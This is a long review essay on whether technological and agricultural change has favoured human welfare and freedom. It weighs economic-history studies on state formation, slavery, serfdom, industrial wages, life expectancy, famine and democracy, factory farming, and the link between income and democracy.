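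Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021), in *The Origin of the State*, tested this idea statistically. They argue that the kind of food people grew mattered more to the rise of states than the surplus that farming produced. The usual theory is that this surplus supported rulers and soldiers, but they reply that before modern times extra food generally led to a larger population, with little left over. Cereals ripen together and have to last the year, so a tax collector can come after the harvest and take a share. Farmers can dig up cassava at any time of year, and it rots soon afterwards, so a tax collector would never find much to take.

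Their main data come from the Ethnographic Atlas, a database of more than 1,200 societies, mostly as observers found them in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Its scale of political hierarchy has five steps, from no authority above the village to a large state. Societies that lived mainly on cereals were 0.7 of a step higher than others. But rulers may have made people grow cereals, which would produce the same correlation. To address this, the economists used only the variation in crop choice predicted by how many more calories cereals would yield than roots and tubers in the local climate. The estimate then rose to about 1.2 steps, slightly more than the difference between a tribe and a small chiefdom. Land fertility had no separate effect.

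They also studied the exchange of crops between the Americas and the Old World after 1492, which changed what almost every region could grow. Hierarchy increased where the new crops gave cereals a greater advantage over roots, but not where they merely made the land more productive. This is better evidence than the comparison between societies because it follows the same places over time.

In a replication also called *The Origin of the State*, Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023) reproduced the Ethnographic Atlas results and then varied the method. When they limited the influence of the most extreme 3% of values for the cereal advantage, the main estimate fell by half and was no longer statistically significant. In one version that accounted for climate zones, hierarchy depended on fertile land rather than cereals, the opposite of the original finding. They did not re-examine the evidence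 from the exchange of crops.

Opie and Atkinson placed 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages and estimated the order in which farming practices and states had appeared. They used a tree because related societies often inherit both crops and forms of government from the same ancestors, so counting each society separately exaggerates the evidence. In their model, states hardly ever emerged without grain. Societies with a state adopted intensive farming about six times as fast as those without one, so intensive farming looked more like a result of the state than a cause. Taxation tended to follow grain, and writing to follow taxation, although they had tax data for only 83 societies.

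This supports the theory about grain, but not conclusively. The method works best when cultures inherit their practices, but people also copy their neighbours. Fourteen of the 90 states with known crops relied mainly on something other than grain. Most of these were in tropical Africa, among speakers of Atlantic–Congo languages, where Opie and Atkinson found no link between grain and states.

A rival theory puts more weight on whether farmers could leave. *The Origins of States* describes work by David Schönholzer and Pieter François, who found that early states tended to form where fertile land was surrounded by much poorer land, as in the Nile valley. Farmers who fled taxes there would have gone hungry, whereas those on the grasslands of western Eurasia could have moved to similar land nearby. Heldring (2025), in *Historical Government*, adds that societies near a state were less likely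 to be states themselves, which he interprets as a sign that many people chose not to have one. He also finds that early societies were at least as likely to become simpler or disappear as to stay the same or grow more complex. He concludes from his survey of the field that theories of how states formed still need more testing.

These studies measure how many layers of authority a society had, not whether its rulers asked for consent, so a democracy like modern Switzerland would be at the top of the scale. The theory also doesn't imply that farmers were always worse off. In Mayshar and colleagues' model, even a selfish ruler leaves farmers better off than bandits would, because he keeps the bandits away and can commit to a lower tax rate.

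### Irrigation and the plough

Karl Wittfogel, a German-American historian, argued in *Oriental Despotism* (1957) that dams and canals needed a central bureaucracy to run them, and that this bureaucracy then dominated everyone else. In *Irrigation and Autocracy* (2017), Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender found evidence that irrigation and autocracy go together. They compared countries by how much irrigation could increase yields, estimated from geography, rather than by how much land was irrigated, because a despot might have ordered the canals. Countries whose farming depended on irrigation are about six points less democratic today on a 21-point scale. Unlike Wittfogel, the three economists argue that large landowners in dry areas gained control of the water, and with it the good land, and were then strong enough to resist democracy. Irrigation also predicts unequal landholding, as it should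 if this explanation is right.

Dry countries have other things in common that might explain the result. Many of those in North Africa and the Middle East share a religion, a history of imperial rule and large oil reserves, and it is hard to separate the effects of all these with so few countries. A similar pattern across regions within countries makes the result more credible. Wingender told ScienceNordic that North African countries are less democratic than European ones largely because of how they used to farm, but an average for the whole world can't establish that about two particular regions.

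The plough may have affected relations within the household. Ester Boserup, a Danish economist, suggested in 1970 that it favoured men, because controlling a plough and the animals that pull it takes strength, while women had done much of the work with hoes. Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested her idea in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013). They worked out what share of each country's present population had ancestors who traditionally used the plough. Women's participation in paid work was around 12 percentage points lower in countries where everyone's ancestors had used it than in countries where no one's had. Men in unequal societies might have been quicker to adopt the plough, so they also compared land suited to wheat, barley and rye, which benefit from ploughing, with land suited to sorghum and millet, which benefit much less.

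According to *Persistence a critical review* (2023), a claim like this has to establish a lasting correlation, a causal effect, and transmission through culture. Immigrants' children provide some evidence of cultural transmission. Those with plough-using ancestors held less equal views about women's work than others who grew up in the same country, under the same laws. The correlation is more open to doubt. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly re-examined 27 studies that trace modern differences to the distant past. Nearby places tend to be alike, and he showed that random patterns drawn on a map could often "explain" the modern outcome as well as the historical cause did. The same problem can affect the work on irrigation and cereals.

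If Boserup was right, the plough reduced women's freedom without any ruler intending it. Theories about bargains between rulers and subjects do not cover this case.

### Cotton and silver

The American South provides the strongest kind of evidence against the bargaining claim, because a new machine made workers more valuable and their owners held them more tightly. Short-staple cotton grew well inland, but its seeds clung to the fibre, and a person could clean only about a pound a day by hand. With Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin, one worker could clean about fifty pounds. The United States produced a few thousand bales in 1790 and about four million in 1860. Over the same period the number of slaves rose from about 700,000 to nearly four million, and owners and traders moved close to a million of them from the older states to the cotton lands. Southern states made it harder to free a slave,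 and several made it a crime to teach slaves to read.

The cotton gin cleaned cotton but did not pick it, so cheaper cleaning increased the demand for pickers. Picking was also easy to supervise, because an overseer could weigh each person's basket. The pickers had almost nowhere to run to, and in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a more valuable crop leads to more coercion when workers have so little chance of escape.

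We can't observe how slavery would have developed in the South without the gin, and other changes also helped it expand. British spinning mills were buying far more cotton, and the government was driving Native Americans off land where it would grow. Most of the growth in the number of slaves came from births, and some of that growth would have happened without the gin. Angela Lakwete showed in *Inventing the Cotton Gin* (2003) that people had used simpler gins for centuries. But planters could hardly have sold as much short-staple cotton as they did without a fast way to clean it.

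The weight of cotton that a slave picked in a day increased about fourfold between 1801 and 1862, or roughly 2.3% a year. Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode calculated this from the daily picking records of 142 plantations in *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy* (2008). They attributed most of the increase to new cotton varieties, many bred from Mexican seed, with bolls that were easier to pick. The historian Edward Baptist argued in *The Half Has Never Been Told* (2014) that planters had achieved the increase by raising quotas and whipping slaves who missed them. Olmstead and Rhode replied in 2018 that planters had used the whip throughout the period, so it could not explain why picking rates kept rising.

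They have the stronger argument on timing, but the effects of seeds and violence are hard to separate. Better plants let each person pick more cotton, and the threat of punishment helped owners get the extra cotton. Free workers whose output had quadrupled might have asked for more pay or gone elsewhere.

Silver mining in the Andes had followed a similar pattern two centuries earlier. In the early 1570s, refiners at Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, began to use mercury to extract silver from ore that had been too poor to smelt. This made it worth digging and crushing far more rock. The Spanish viceroy, Francisco de Toledo, ordered more than 200 communities to send a seventh of their men to work at Potosí and at the mercury mine of Huancavelica. This system, called the mita, lasted from 1573 to 1812.

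Melissa Dell's *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010) studies the mita, Spain's system of forced mine labour, by comparing districts on either side of its boundary, where land and climate were similar. Two centuries after the mita ended, households just inside the boundary consumed about 25% less than those just outside, and their children were about six percentage points more likely to have stunted growth. Dell attributes part of the difference to landowners. Spain kept large estates out of mita districts because they would have competed for workers, while estate owners elsewhere had enough influence to get roads built. Those owners often tied workers to their estates too, so the study compares two harsh systems and doesn't measure what would have happened if the miners had been free.

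### Russian serfs and British servants

Freeing workers has sometimes increased output. In 1861 Alexander II of Russia emancipated more than 20 million privately owned serfs. Andrei Markevich and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya's *The Economic Effects of the Abolition of Serfdom* (2018) compares provinces where serfs had been numerous with provinces where most peasants were already free of private landlords. The serf provinces had been less productive, but after 1861 they partly caught up in grain yields and industrial output. Army recruits born there also grew taller, which suggests that peasants were eating better.

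The most likely reason is that serfs had been hiding how much they could produce. A landlord who saw a good harvest could demand more the next year, so extra effort only brought heavier duties. Emancipation set a fixed amount that peasants owed. The main doubt about the study is that Russia was building railways and reforming local government in the same decades, and these changes may have helped the serf provinces more. To check their result, the two economists used Catherine the Great's takeover of the monasteries' estates in 1764, which left some provinces with fewer private serfs for reasons unrelated to their later growth. They reached similar conclusions.

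The tsar had motives besides efficiency. Russia had just lost the Crimean War, and in 1856 Alexander warned the nobles of Moscow that it would be better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below. Under the settlement, peasants had to pay for their land in instalments, often at inflated prices, and the village commune held the land and could redistribute it. Markevich and Zhuravskaya found that communal ownership held productivity back.

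Britain had no serfs in 1861, but employers could still have workers prosecuted for leaving. Under the Master and Servant Acts, a worker who broke a contract could go to prison, while an employer who did so normally faced only a civil claim. *Coercive Contract Enforcement* (Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman, 2013) studies these prosecutions, which numbered about 10,000 a year between 1858 and 1875. It uses changes in the prices of textiles, coal and iron to identify booms unrelated to local courts. Prosecutions rose when a district's main industry was booming and its workers could have found better pay elsewhere.

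Parliament ended the criminal penalties in 1875. Wages then rose most in the counties that had prosecuted most, and began to respond more to booms. Some workers may also have lost some security. Naidu and Yuchtman argue that the old contracts offered lower but steadier wages, because an employer could promise not to cut pay in a slump only if he could stop his workers leaving in a boom. Still, unions had campaigned against the law for years, and the repeal came eight years after many urban workers had won the vote. British industry had needed these men for decades before the repeal, and in good years employers had used the courts to keep them.

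### Did slavery end because it stopped paying?

If slavery ended when it became unprofitable, economic progress might eventually free everyone. The historian Eric Williams gave the classic version of this view in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that profits from slavery helped finance British industry, but that the sugar colonies declined after the American Revolution. By the time Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833, manufacturers wanted free trade and had no use for an expensive, protected colonial system. In his view, humanitarian campaigners mattered, but they succeeded because powerful economic interests had changed.

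Seymour Drescher answered Williams in *Econocide* (1977), using trade figures to show that the slave colonies were worth at least as much to Britain in the years before 1807 as they had been before the American Revolution, and that they still had new land to plant. He concluded that Britain had damaged a flourishing part of its own economy by banning the slave trade. David Ryden gave Williams some support in *West Indian Slavery and British Abolition* (2009), arguing that the colonies were producing too much sugar by 1807 and that planters were in financial trouble. But a period of bad prices does not establish the lasting decline that Williams's argument needed, and falling profits would not explain why Parliament banned the trade when it could have let merchants abandon it.

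The American evidence fits Williams's type of explanation even less well. Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman calculated in *Time on the Cross* (1974) that Southern slave farms produced about 35% more than free Northern farms from the same land, labour and capital. Critics, including Gavin Wright, replied that the figures came from a year of exceptional cotton harvests and high demand, and so reflected the value of cotton more than the efficiency of slavery. Historians also criticised the book for understating how brutally owners treated slaves. Few economic historians now doubt its narrower claim that slavery was profitable in 1860 and showed no sign of ending by itself.

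In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Brown gives a political explanation for why a movement against slavery appeared in Britain in the 1780s. Many people there had disliked slavery for decades without organising against it, and Brown argues that the American Revolution changed this. During the quarrel each side accused the other of hypocrisy about liberty, and after Britain lost the war, opposing the slave trade became a way to show that the nation and its empire still deserved respect. Quakers and evangelicals, who had their own reasons, turned this mood into an organised campaign. Brown thinks the campaign might easily not have happened, or might have come much later, if Britain had kept its American colonies.

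This explains how the movement began better than it explains how it won. Pennsylvania passed a gradual emancipation law in 1780, before the British campaign began, and the slaves of Saint-Domingue (now Haiti), which had been the world's richest sugar colony, won their own freedom in the 1790s. In Jamaica, a large slave revolt in the winter of 1831 persuaded some in Britain that keeping slavery would be dangerous. So the end of slavery probably did not depend on one war, though its timing may have. Britain was the leading naval power and used its fleet and treaties against other countries' slave traders. Without a mass campaign there, slavery could have lasted much longer.

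Abolition did not always increase output either. Jamaica's sugar production fell by about half in the years after emancipation, largely because many former slaves preferred to farm for themselves. They were surely better off, though abolition would look like a failure if judged only by exports.

Even when freeing workers raises output, their owners can lose. Suppose a serf produces grain worth $100 and his lord lets him keep $50. As a free man he works harder and produces $120, but landowners now have to compete for him, so he ends up with $90. The lord's income falls from $50 to $30, so he will resist. The serf could offer him an extra $30 a year for his freedom, which would leave each of them with $60. But the serf can't pay up front, because the lord can already take any savings he has, and once he is free the lord may not be able to make him pay. This is the commitment problem again,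 this time because the lord can't rely on the worker's promise, and it can keep serfdom in place even when freedom would raise output.

Governments sometimes overcame the owners' resistance by making others compensate them. Russian peasants kept paying for their land until 1907. British taxpayers gave slave owners £20 million, about 40% of a year's government spending, and the slaves received nothing. American slaves were worth about $3 billion to their owners in 1860. In 1862, Abraham Lincoln offered to compensate the slave states that had stayed in the Union, but they refused.

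## Wages, health and the treatment of the weak

Cotton planters got more and more cotton from each slave, with no sign that the slaves lived any better. Output alone is therefore not enough to judge whether technology improves welfare, so historians also use skeletons, wages, heights and death rates. By all of these measures, most people today are far better off than people in 1800, but the gains often came generations after the technology.

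### Skeletons of early farmers

Farming allowed many more people to live on the same land. To find out whether it also made them healthier, archaeologists look for signs of childhood hardship. A child who is very ill or hungry may stop forming tooth enamel for a while, which leaves a permanent groove. Adult height reflects childhood diet and disease, as well as genes.

Researchers in the 1980s found that people generally became shorter and showed more signs of bone disease when they took up farming. Most later work agrees, according to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, which attributes the decline to narrower diets, failed harvests and the infections that spread in permanent settlements. In the Nile Basin, the frequency of enamel defects rose from about 40% to 70% when farming began, according to *Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations from the Hamrin Basin*. Macintosh, Pinhasi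 and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, measured 407 skeletons from central and south-eastern Europe and found stunted growth among early farmers, followed by about 6,000 years of gradual recovery. But the decline was not universal. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* cites a growing number of studies in which foragers and farmers differed much less.

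Researchers also disagree about how to interpret damaged skeletons. In *The Osteological Paradox* (1992), James Wood and colleagues pointed out that a groove or lesion takes time to form, so it marks someone who survived the illness for a while. A child who dies of an infection within days leaves an unmarked skeleton. A cemetery with more damaged bones could therefore belong to a healthier village. Average age at death is misleading too, because a growing population has more children and so buries more of them, even if each child's chance of survival is unchanged.

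Height is less open to this objection, but Europe's first farmers were largely migrants from Anatolia and may have had genes for shorter stature. To account for this, Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues used ancient DNA in a 2022 study to predict the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans. Even allowing for genes, early farmers were nearly 4 cm shorter than the people before them. This is good evidence that farming harmed health in Europe for a long time, though we can't learn from bones how to weigh that harm against the larger number of people who got to live.

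### Engels' pause

British industrialization is much better documented, but economic historians still disagree about it. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compares output per worker with the real wage, what workers' pay would buy. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and the real wage by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in the 1840s that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers.

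Allen attributes the delay in wage growth to a shortage of capital. The new techniques required machines, factories and whole towns, which were funded mainly from profits. While capital was scarce it earned high returns, and its share of national income rose from about 20% to over 40%. Owners reinvested part of their profits until, around the middle of the century, there was enough capital for the new techniques. Wages then rose with output. When Allen removed population growth from his model, so that there were fewer new workers to equip, the delay disappeared.

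Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes several of these figures. He calculates that output per worker rose by 39%, not 46%. The 12% figure for wages comes from Charles Feinstein's index, and using Allen's own price index raises it to 18%. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf put the increase at 35%, and Gregory Clark puts it at 46.5%, which would mean that wages grew faster than output per worker.

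These estimates differ so much because a real wage is a money wage divided by the cost of living, and historians have to decide how much workers spent on bread, rent, fuel and clothes, and what each cost. Many also multiply a day's pay by a guess at how many days people worked, whereas Humphries and Weisdorf used the pay of workers hired by the year. Allen and Crafts prefer the lower estimates. Even Clark's figure amounts to only about 0.6% a year, which few workers would have noticed from one year to the next.

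Crafts disagrees more fundamentally about who gained. Cotton cloth was becoming much cheaper, but workers spent most of their money on food and rent. A mill owner therefore had to sell more cloth to pay each worker, although the worker could buy little more with the money. Crafts measured wages against the prices of what Britain produced, and found that labour received 61% of national income in 1770 and 60% in 1860. In Allen's data, labour's share fell to 44%. Profits rose from 17% to 31% in Crafts's figures, but mainly at the expense of landowners' rents. He adds that the population was growing so fast that real wages would have fallen by about a quarter by 1820 if they had responded as they did in earlier centuries.

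If Crafts is right, living standards rose slowly because the early machines raised productivity slowly, not because owners took an unusual share. Some workers, such as handloom weavers, still suffered badly. Machine spinning at first gave them plenty of yarn, and their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805. After the power loom arrived, their pay fell back to 75 pence by 1830, and their number fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 by 1850.

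Height records suggest that living conditions can worsen even while wages slowly rise. In *Height, Health and History* (1990), Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory used army records to show that British recruits born around the middle of the nineteenth century were shorter than those born a generation earlier. John Komlos thought the decline had begun in the late eighteenth century. But British soldiers were volunteers, and in 2017 Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz objected that taller, healthier men may have stopped enlisting as other jobs improved. Recruits could then have become shorter even if the population did not.

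Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy in Britain's largest provincial cities fell to about 29 years in the 1830s, compared with about 41 for England and Wales as a whole. People kept moving to these cities for work, so some of them accepted a greater risk of death in return for higher pay, but their children faced that risk without choosing it.

### Longer lives

Life expectancy at birth is the average age a newborn would reach if death rates at every age stayed as they were in the year of birth. It was about 29 years worldwide in 1850 and is about 73 today. Much of the increase comes from fewer children dying. If four babies in ten die at the age of one and the rest live to 55, life expectancy is only 33. Around 1800, roughly four children in ten died before they were five, and now about one in twenty-seven does. These figures don't measure pain, disability or freedom,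 but most parents would consider their children's survival an important part of welfare.

In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston asked how much of this improvement came from higher incomes. He plotted countries' life expectancy against their income per head for the 1900s, 1930s and 1960s. In each period the curve rose steeply among poor countries and flattened among rich ones, but it also moved upwards over time. A country needed almost three times as much income in the 1930s as in the 1960s to reach a given life expectancy between 40 and 60.

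An invented example shows how Preston separated the two effects. Suppose a country's income rises from $1,000 to $2,000 between the 1930s and the 1960s, and its life expectancy rises from 40 to 58. If countries with $2,000 had a life expectancy of 44 in the 1930s, higher income explains four of the eighteen years. The other fourteen come from the upward movement of the curve. Applying this reasoning to real data, he attributed between 75% and 90% of the world's gain over those three decades to causes other than a country's own income growth.

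He gave most of the credit to medical knowledge and public health, including vaccines, antibiotics, insecticides and clean water. His method can't prove this, because the upward shift in the curve includes the effects of everything else that changed at a given income, and mothers' schooling may well explain part of it. New drugs can't explain the whole rise, because a companion study summarised in AcaWiki's *Contribution of Economic Factors to Declines in Mortality during the Twentieth Century* found that the curve had already risen between 1900 and 1930, before doctors had antibiotics. Income still matters, and Cutler, Deaton and Lleras-Muney (2006) found that average health outside the rich countries is strongly correlated with it.

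Preston's result is some of the best evidence for the welfare claim. A vaccine works as well under a dictator as under an elected government, and a poor country can use it even if it never had the institutions that produced it.

### Famine, elections and infant deaths

A government still has to want to use the means available to it. Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher, argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981) he had shown that people can starve even when their country has enough food, because they cannot afford it. Two to three million people died in Bengal in 1943, when wartime inflation made rice too expensive for labourers. A government can usually prevent such deaths cheaply by paying people for public works or handing out food. Newspapers alert it to the danger, and elections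 give it a reason to act. India has had food crises since independence in 1947, but none on the scale of the Bengal famine.

China is Sen's main contrast. During the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported imaginary harvests and the state took grain based on those reports. No newspaper could contradict the reports, and Mao dismissed his defence minister for criticising the policy. Estimates of deaths from the famine range from about 15 million to 45 million, and the journalist Yang Jisheng put the number at 36 million.

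Sen's rule covers only "substantial" famines, so the deaths from hunger under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005 do not clearly refute it. Ireland in the 1840s is a harder case, because about a million people died even though the United Kingdom had an elected parliament and newspapers that reported the famine. However, few Irish people could vote, and British voters had little to fear from Irish hunger. A free press seems to help most when the hungry, or people who care about them, can remove the government.

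China also saved a vast number of lives. Its life expectancy rose from 35–40 in 1949 to about 65 in 1980, when India's was still below 55. Kimberly Babiarz and colleagues estimated in 2015 that schooling and public health campaigns together explained 50–70% of the fall in child deaths under Mao. Sen and Jean Drèze calculated that India's higher ordinary death rate meant as many extra deaths every eight years as China's famine caused in total. Ordinary malnutrition rarely makes headlines, so an elected government can survive decades of it even though it would fall if it allowed a famine.

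African democratization in the 1990s allows a closer test. Kudamatsu (2007), in *Has Democratization Reduced Infant Mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa?*, used surveys from 28 countries in which women listed all their births, including babies who had died. He compared babies born to the same mother before and after democratization, so lasting differences between families could not explain the result. Infant mortality fell by 1.2 percentage points, or 12% of the average, according to the published version's abstract in a DemocracySpot post of the same title. With a couple of exceptions, it did not fall in countries where the dictator won multiparty elections.

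Transitions to democracy have not reduced child deaths everywhere. *Where has democracy helped the poor* (2024) compares child deaths after 61 transitions with the number expected had authoritarian rule continued. Deaths fell faster than expected in 21 countries and more slowly in 8, with no measurable difference in 32. Madagascar had 29% fewer deaths than expected and Chile almost 50% more. Chile's child mortality was already low at its transition and continued to fall, so the large percentage represents fairly few children. Many of the biggest gains were in sub-Saharan Africa, which agrees with Kudamatsu.

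Rapid health gains have not required liberal institutions. The stronger case for elections and a free press is that they make the worst disasters less likely, a benefit that average life expectancy over several decades can easily hide.

### Who gets the gains

Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that new technology benefits most people only under certain conditions. "Technological change is never enough by itself to raise wages," they write, in a passage quoted by City Journal's *Review of Power and Progress*. If new machines let ten workers make the 1,000 chairs a week that once took a furniture maker 100 workers, output per worker rises tenfold, but the owner has no reason to hire an eleventh worker or to pay the ten more. Wages are more likely to rise if machines create new tasks for people, but workers also need enough power to claim a share of the gains. They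 can lack that power, as in medieval Europe, where monasteries had local monopolies over mills.

Loungani (2023) believes that machines did not raise workers' incomes for almost a hundred years after the Industrial Revolution began, and credits unions with much of the later improvement in wages. *Live Long and Prosper* also argues that automation and globalization since 1980 have left many workers behind in a similar way.

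Allen's work provides a serious reply, even though his wage figures support their account of the early decades. In his model, wages began to rise with output once enough capital had accumulated. The timing fits, since British real wages were rising well before most working men could vote and before unions began to gain secure legal protection in 1871. The Chartists, a mass movement for the vote, had failed in 1848. An economic historian reviewing the book for the Cato Institute adds that people also worked long hours in fields and workshops, so long factory hours do not show that industry made life worse.

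Wages rose after Britain stopped prosecuting workers for leaving their jobs, which suggests that power affected how much workers gained, but not that wages could rise only with such reforms. Acemoglu and Johnson also want to steer innovation away from automation, though Noah Smith was not convinced by this part of their book. A society could protect workers' right to leave or organise without deciding which machines engineers should build.

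### Farm animals

People depend on farm animals, which cannot bargain, leave or vote. Their condition shows how efficiency can affect those who have no power. It cannot refute the claim that technological progress favours human welfare, because that claim does not cover animals.

According to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, which uses United Nations data, people slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, most of them chickens. That is nearly eleven for every person alive. The number rose by about 1.85% in a year, twice as fast as the human population. Our World in Data cites two estimates for farmed fish killed in 2019: 77 billion (with a range from 29 to 149 billion) and 124 billion.

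Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) reports that about 74% of land livestock live on factory farms, which confine large numbers of animals. The share in the United States is 99%, based on a farm census. The global figure depends partly on assumptions whose basis is poorly documented.

Breeding has changed the animals themselves. *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers* (Riber and Wurtz, 2024) reports that the growth rate of meat chickens increased by more than 400% between 1957 and 2005. The feed needed for each kilogram of growth fell by half, which is one reason chicken is so cheap, according to *Bacterial chondronecrosis with osteomyelitis lameness in broiler chickens*. Riber and Wurtz found that faster-growing birds have more leg, skin and heart disorders, cope worse with heat and die more often. *Assessment of Welfare Problems in Broilers* describes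 an experiment with 328 fast-growing birds in which the share that walked badly rose from 8.8% in week six to 85% in week nine. Most farms slaughter chickens before week nine, so the week-six figure is closer to normal practice.

A chicken's behaviour gives some indication of how it feels. When T. C. Danbury and colleagues offered chickens a choice of feed in 2000, lame birds ate more of the feed containing a painkiller than healthy birds did, and the lamest ate the most.

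A farmer who loses a few more birds can still make more money if the rest grow faster on less feed, so competition favours the breed that suffers more. The law does little to prevent this because, as Open Philanthropy points out, cruelty laws typically exempt farm animals. Yet between 62% and 79% of people surveyed in the United States, Brazil, India and Russia agreed that farm animals feel pain about as much as humans do.

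Public concern has changed some practices. The free-range share of British egg production rose from 10% in 1996 to 75% in 2025, according to Our World in Data. Progress in the European Union has been slower. About 1.4 million people signed a petition against cages, and the European Commission promised to propose a law by the end of 2023. It missed that deadline, and an EU court has now ruled that it must provide a new timetable, Mediafax reports.

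A draft that leaked in November 2026 would give existing egg farms until about 2040 to abandon cages. In 2025, cages still held 135 million hens, or 34.5% of the EU's flock. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* adds that the draft would also end the routine killing of male chicks, about 330 million a year, mainly by using machines that identify an embryo's sex before it hatches. The Commission estimates that the two changes would together add about 0.3 euro cents to the cost of producing an egg.

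## Comparisons across countries: wealth, oil and democracy

Cotton planters tightened their hold on their workers after a machine made those workers more valuable, but British industrial workers eventually won the right to leave. More case histories would not show which outcome is typical, so political scientists and economists also compare all the countries for which they have figures. They usually use income per head as a proxy for technology, because most countries, with the main exception of oil exporters, become rich by using better techniques.

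In 1959 the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset observed that richer countries were more often democratic. He thought that factories, cities, schooling and wealth tended to develop together and lead to democracy, an idea now known as modernization theory. Researchers have argued about the correlation ever since, and new statistical methods have more than once reversed the apparent conclusion.

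### Creating democracies or keeping them

Lipset's correlation could arise because dictatorships are more likely to fall as their countries grow richer, or because democracies begin for unrelated reasons, such as a lost war or a dictator's death, and then last longer in rich countries. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, tried to separate these possibilities by counting how often dictatorships and democracies ended in 135 countries between 1950 and 1990.

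| Income per head (1985 dollars) | Dictatorships that ended, per year | Democracies that ended, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 0.7% | 12.5% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| $2,001–3,000 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| $3,001–4,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| $4,001–5,000 | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| $5,001–6,000 | 6.4% | 0.9% |
| $6,001–7,000 | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| Over $7,000 | 3.3% | 0% |

Democracies were more likely to survive at each higher level of income. In the poorest countries, a democracy's expected lifespan was eight years. Thirty-two democracies spent a combined 736 years with incomes per person above $6,055, Argentina's level in 1975, and none fell while above that level.

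Most of the correlation between wealth and democracy could arise because democracies last longer in richer countries. If dictatorships everywhere fell at a rate of 2% a year, about the average in these data, only about 14% of the poorest countries would be democracies in the long run, because democracies there fall so often. Above $5,000 per person, where only two democracies fell in a combined 853 years of democratic rule, the share would be about 90%.

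Przeworski and Limongi concluded that there were no grounds to believe that development breeds democracies. Their own figures hardly support so strong a claim, since dictatorships fell almost ten times as often at incomes of $5,001–6,000 as they did below $1,000. Dictatorships fell less often above $7,000, but that rate is based on a single transition in thirty years of dictatorship. Their argument about timing is better. Taiwan had an income per person of $968 in 1961 and held its first contested presidential election in the mid-1990s. A dictatorship with a 2% annual chance of falling for unrelated reasons would have had about an even chance of ending in that time, whether or not its economy grew.

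Their finding on survival now has at least one exception. V-Dem reclassified Hungary as an electoral autocracy in the late 2010s, at an income far above Argentina's in 1975. Hungary's elected government had weakened the courts and the press over several years, without a coup, which suggests that wealth may protect a democracy less well against its own elected leaders than against a coup. Such cases are still rare in rich countries, and Boix wrote in 2023 that there was little evidence of developed democracies reverting.

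### The correlation disappears

Rich countries differ from poor ones in much more than income. In *Income and Democracy*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) tried to control for the lasting differences with a panel study that gave each country its own baseline (country fixed effects).

In an example with invented figures, American income rises by 50% over twenty years and the country's democracy score goes from 0.9 to 1.0, while Colombian income doubles and its score goes from 0.4 to 0.5. The richer country is much more democratic at both the start and the end, as Lipset would expect. But Colombia's income grows faster, and its score rises by the same 0.1. Country fixed effects remove the permanent gap of 0.5 between the two countries, and a similar adjustment for each year removes the gain of 0.1 that they share, which leaves no difference in democracy for income to explain.

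The real data showed much the same pattern. The economists converted political rights ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation, to a scale from 0 to 1. For 1960–2000, the older method gave an income coefficient of 0.072, which means that 10% more income was associated with a score about 0.007 higher five years later. Adding fixed effects reduced the coefficient to 0.010, with a standard error of 0.035.

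By the usual rule of two standard errors either way, the true coefficient could lie between about −0.06 and 0.08. That range still includes the old estimate, so this result is less decisive than it first appears. But Acemoglu and colleagues tried many other versions, and one gave −0.129, with a margin of error that clearly excludes the old estimate. Countries whose incomes grew faster between 1900 and 2000 also did not become more democratic than others, though only 37 countries had the data for this comparison.

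To explain why rich countries are democratic today if income didn't make them so, the economists propose that countries took different paths at critical moments in the last 500 years, some towards prosperity and democracy and others towards poverty and dictatorship. For many countries the critical moment was European colonization. Among former colonies, the link between growth and democracy since 1500 disappears once the economists account for population density in 1500, the date of independence, and the limits on early rulers' power. If they are right, a technology that enriched a country whose institutions had started badly would not also make it freer.

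A follow-up, *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis*, used the same approach to study transitions and found that income neither brought about democracy nor prevented its collapse. This result also contradicts Przeworski and Limongi.

### Longer periods and delayed effects

Fixed-effects estimates rely only on changes within countries, and democracy scores changed little in the late twentieth century in countries that were already rich. Of the 53 democracies in 1960, 45 were still democratic thirty years later, and a perfect score cannot rise. *Democracy, Development, and the International System* (Boix 2011) therefore uses data starting in 1820, when there were hardly any democracies, and keeps the country and year effects.

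Income then mattered again. In data taken every ten years, the long-run coefficient was 0.198, which Boix interprets as a gain of 0.2 points on the 0–1 scale each time income doubles. If he measured income in natural logarithms, as economists usually do, the gain would be about 0.14. Either gain is substantial for rich countries, where income has risen more than tenfold in two centuries. Incomes before 1900 are rough reconstructions, but the result also holds for the twentieth century alone. The 2008 study also included a test over a long period, and Boix thinks it missed the effect because it used only about 25 countries, with six observations for each.

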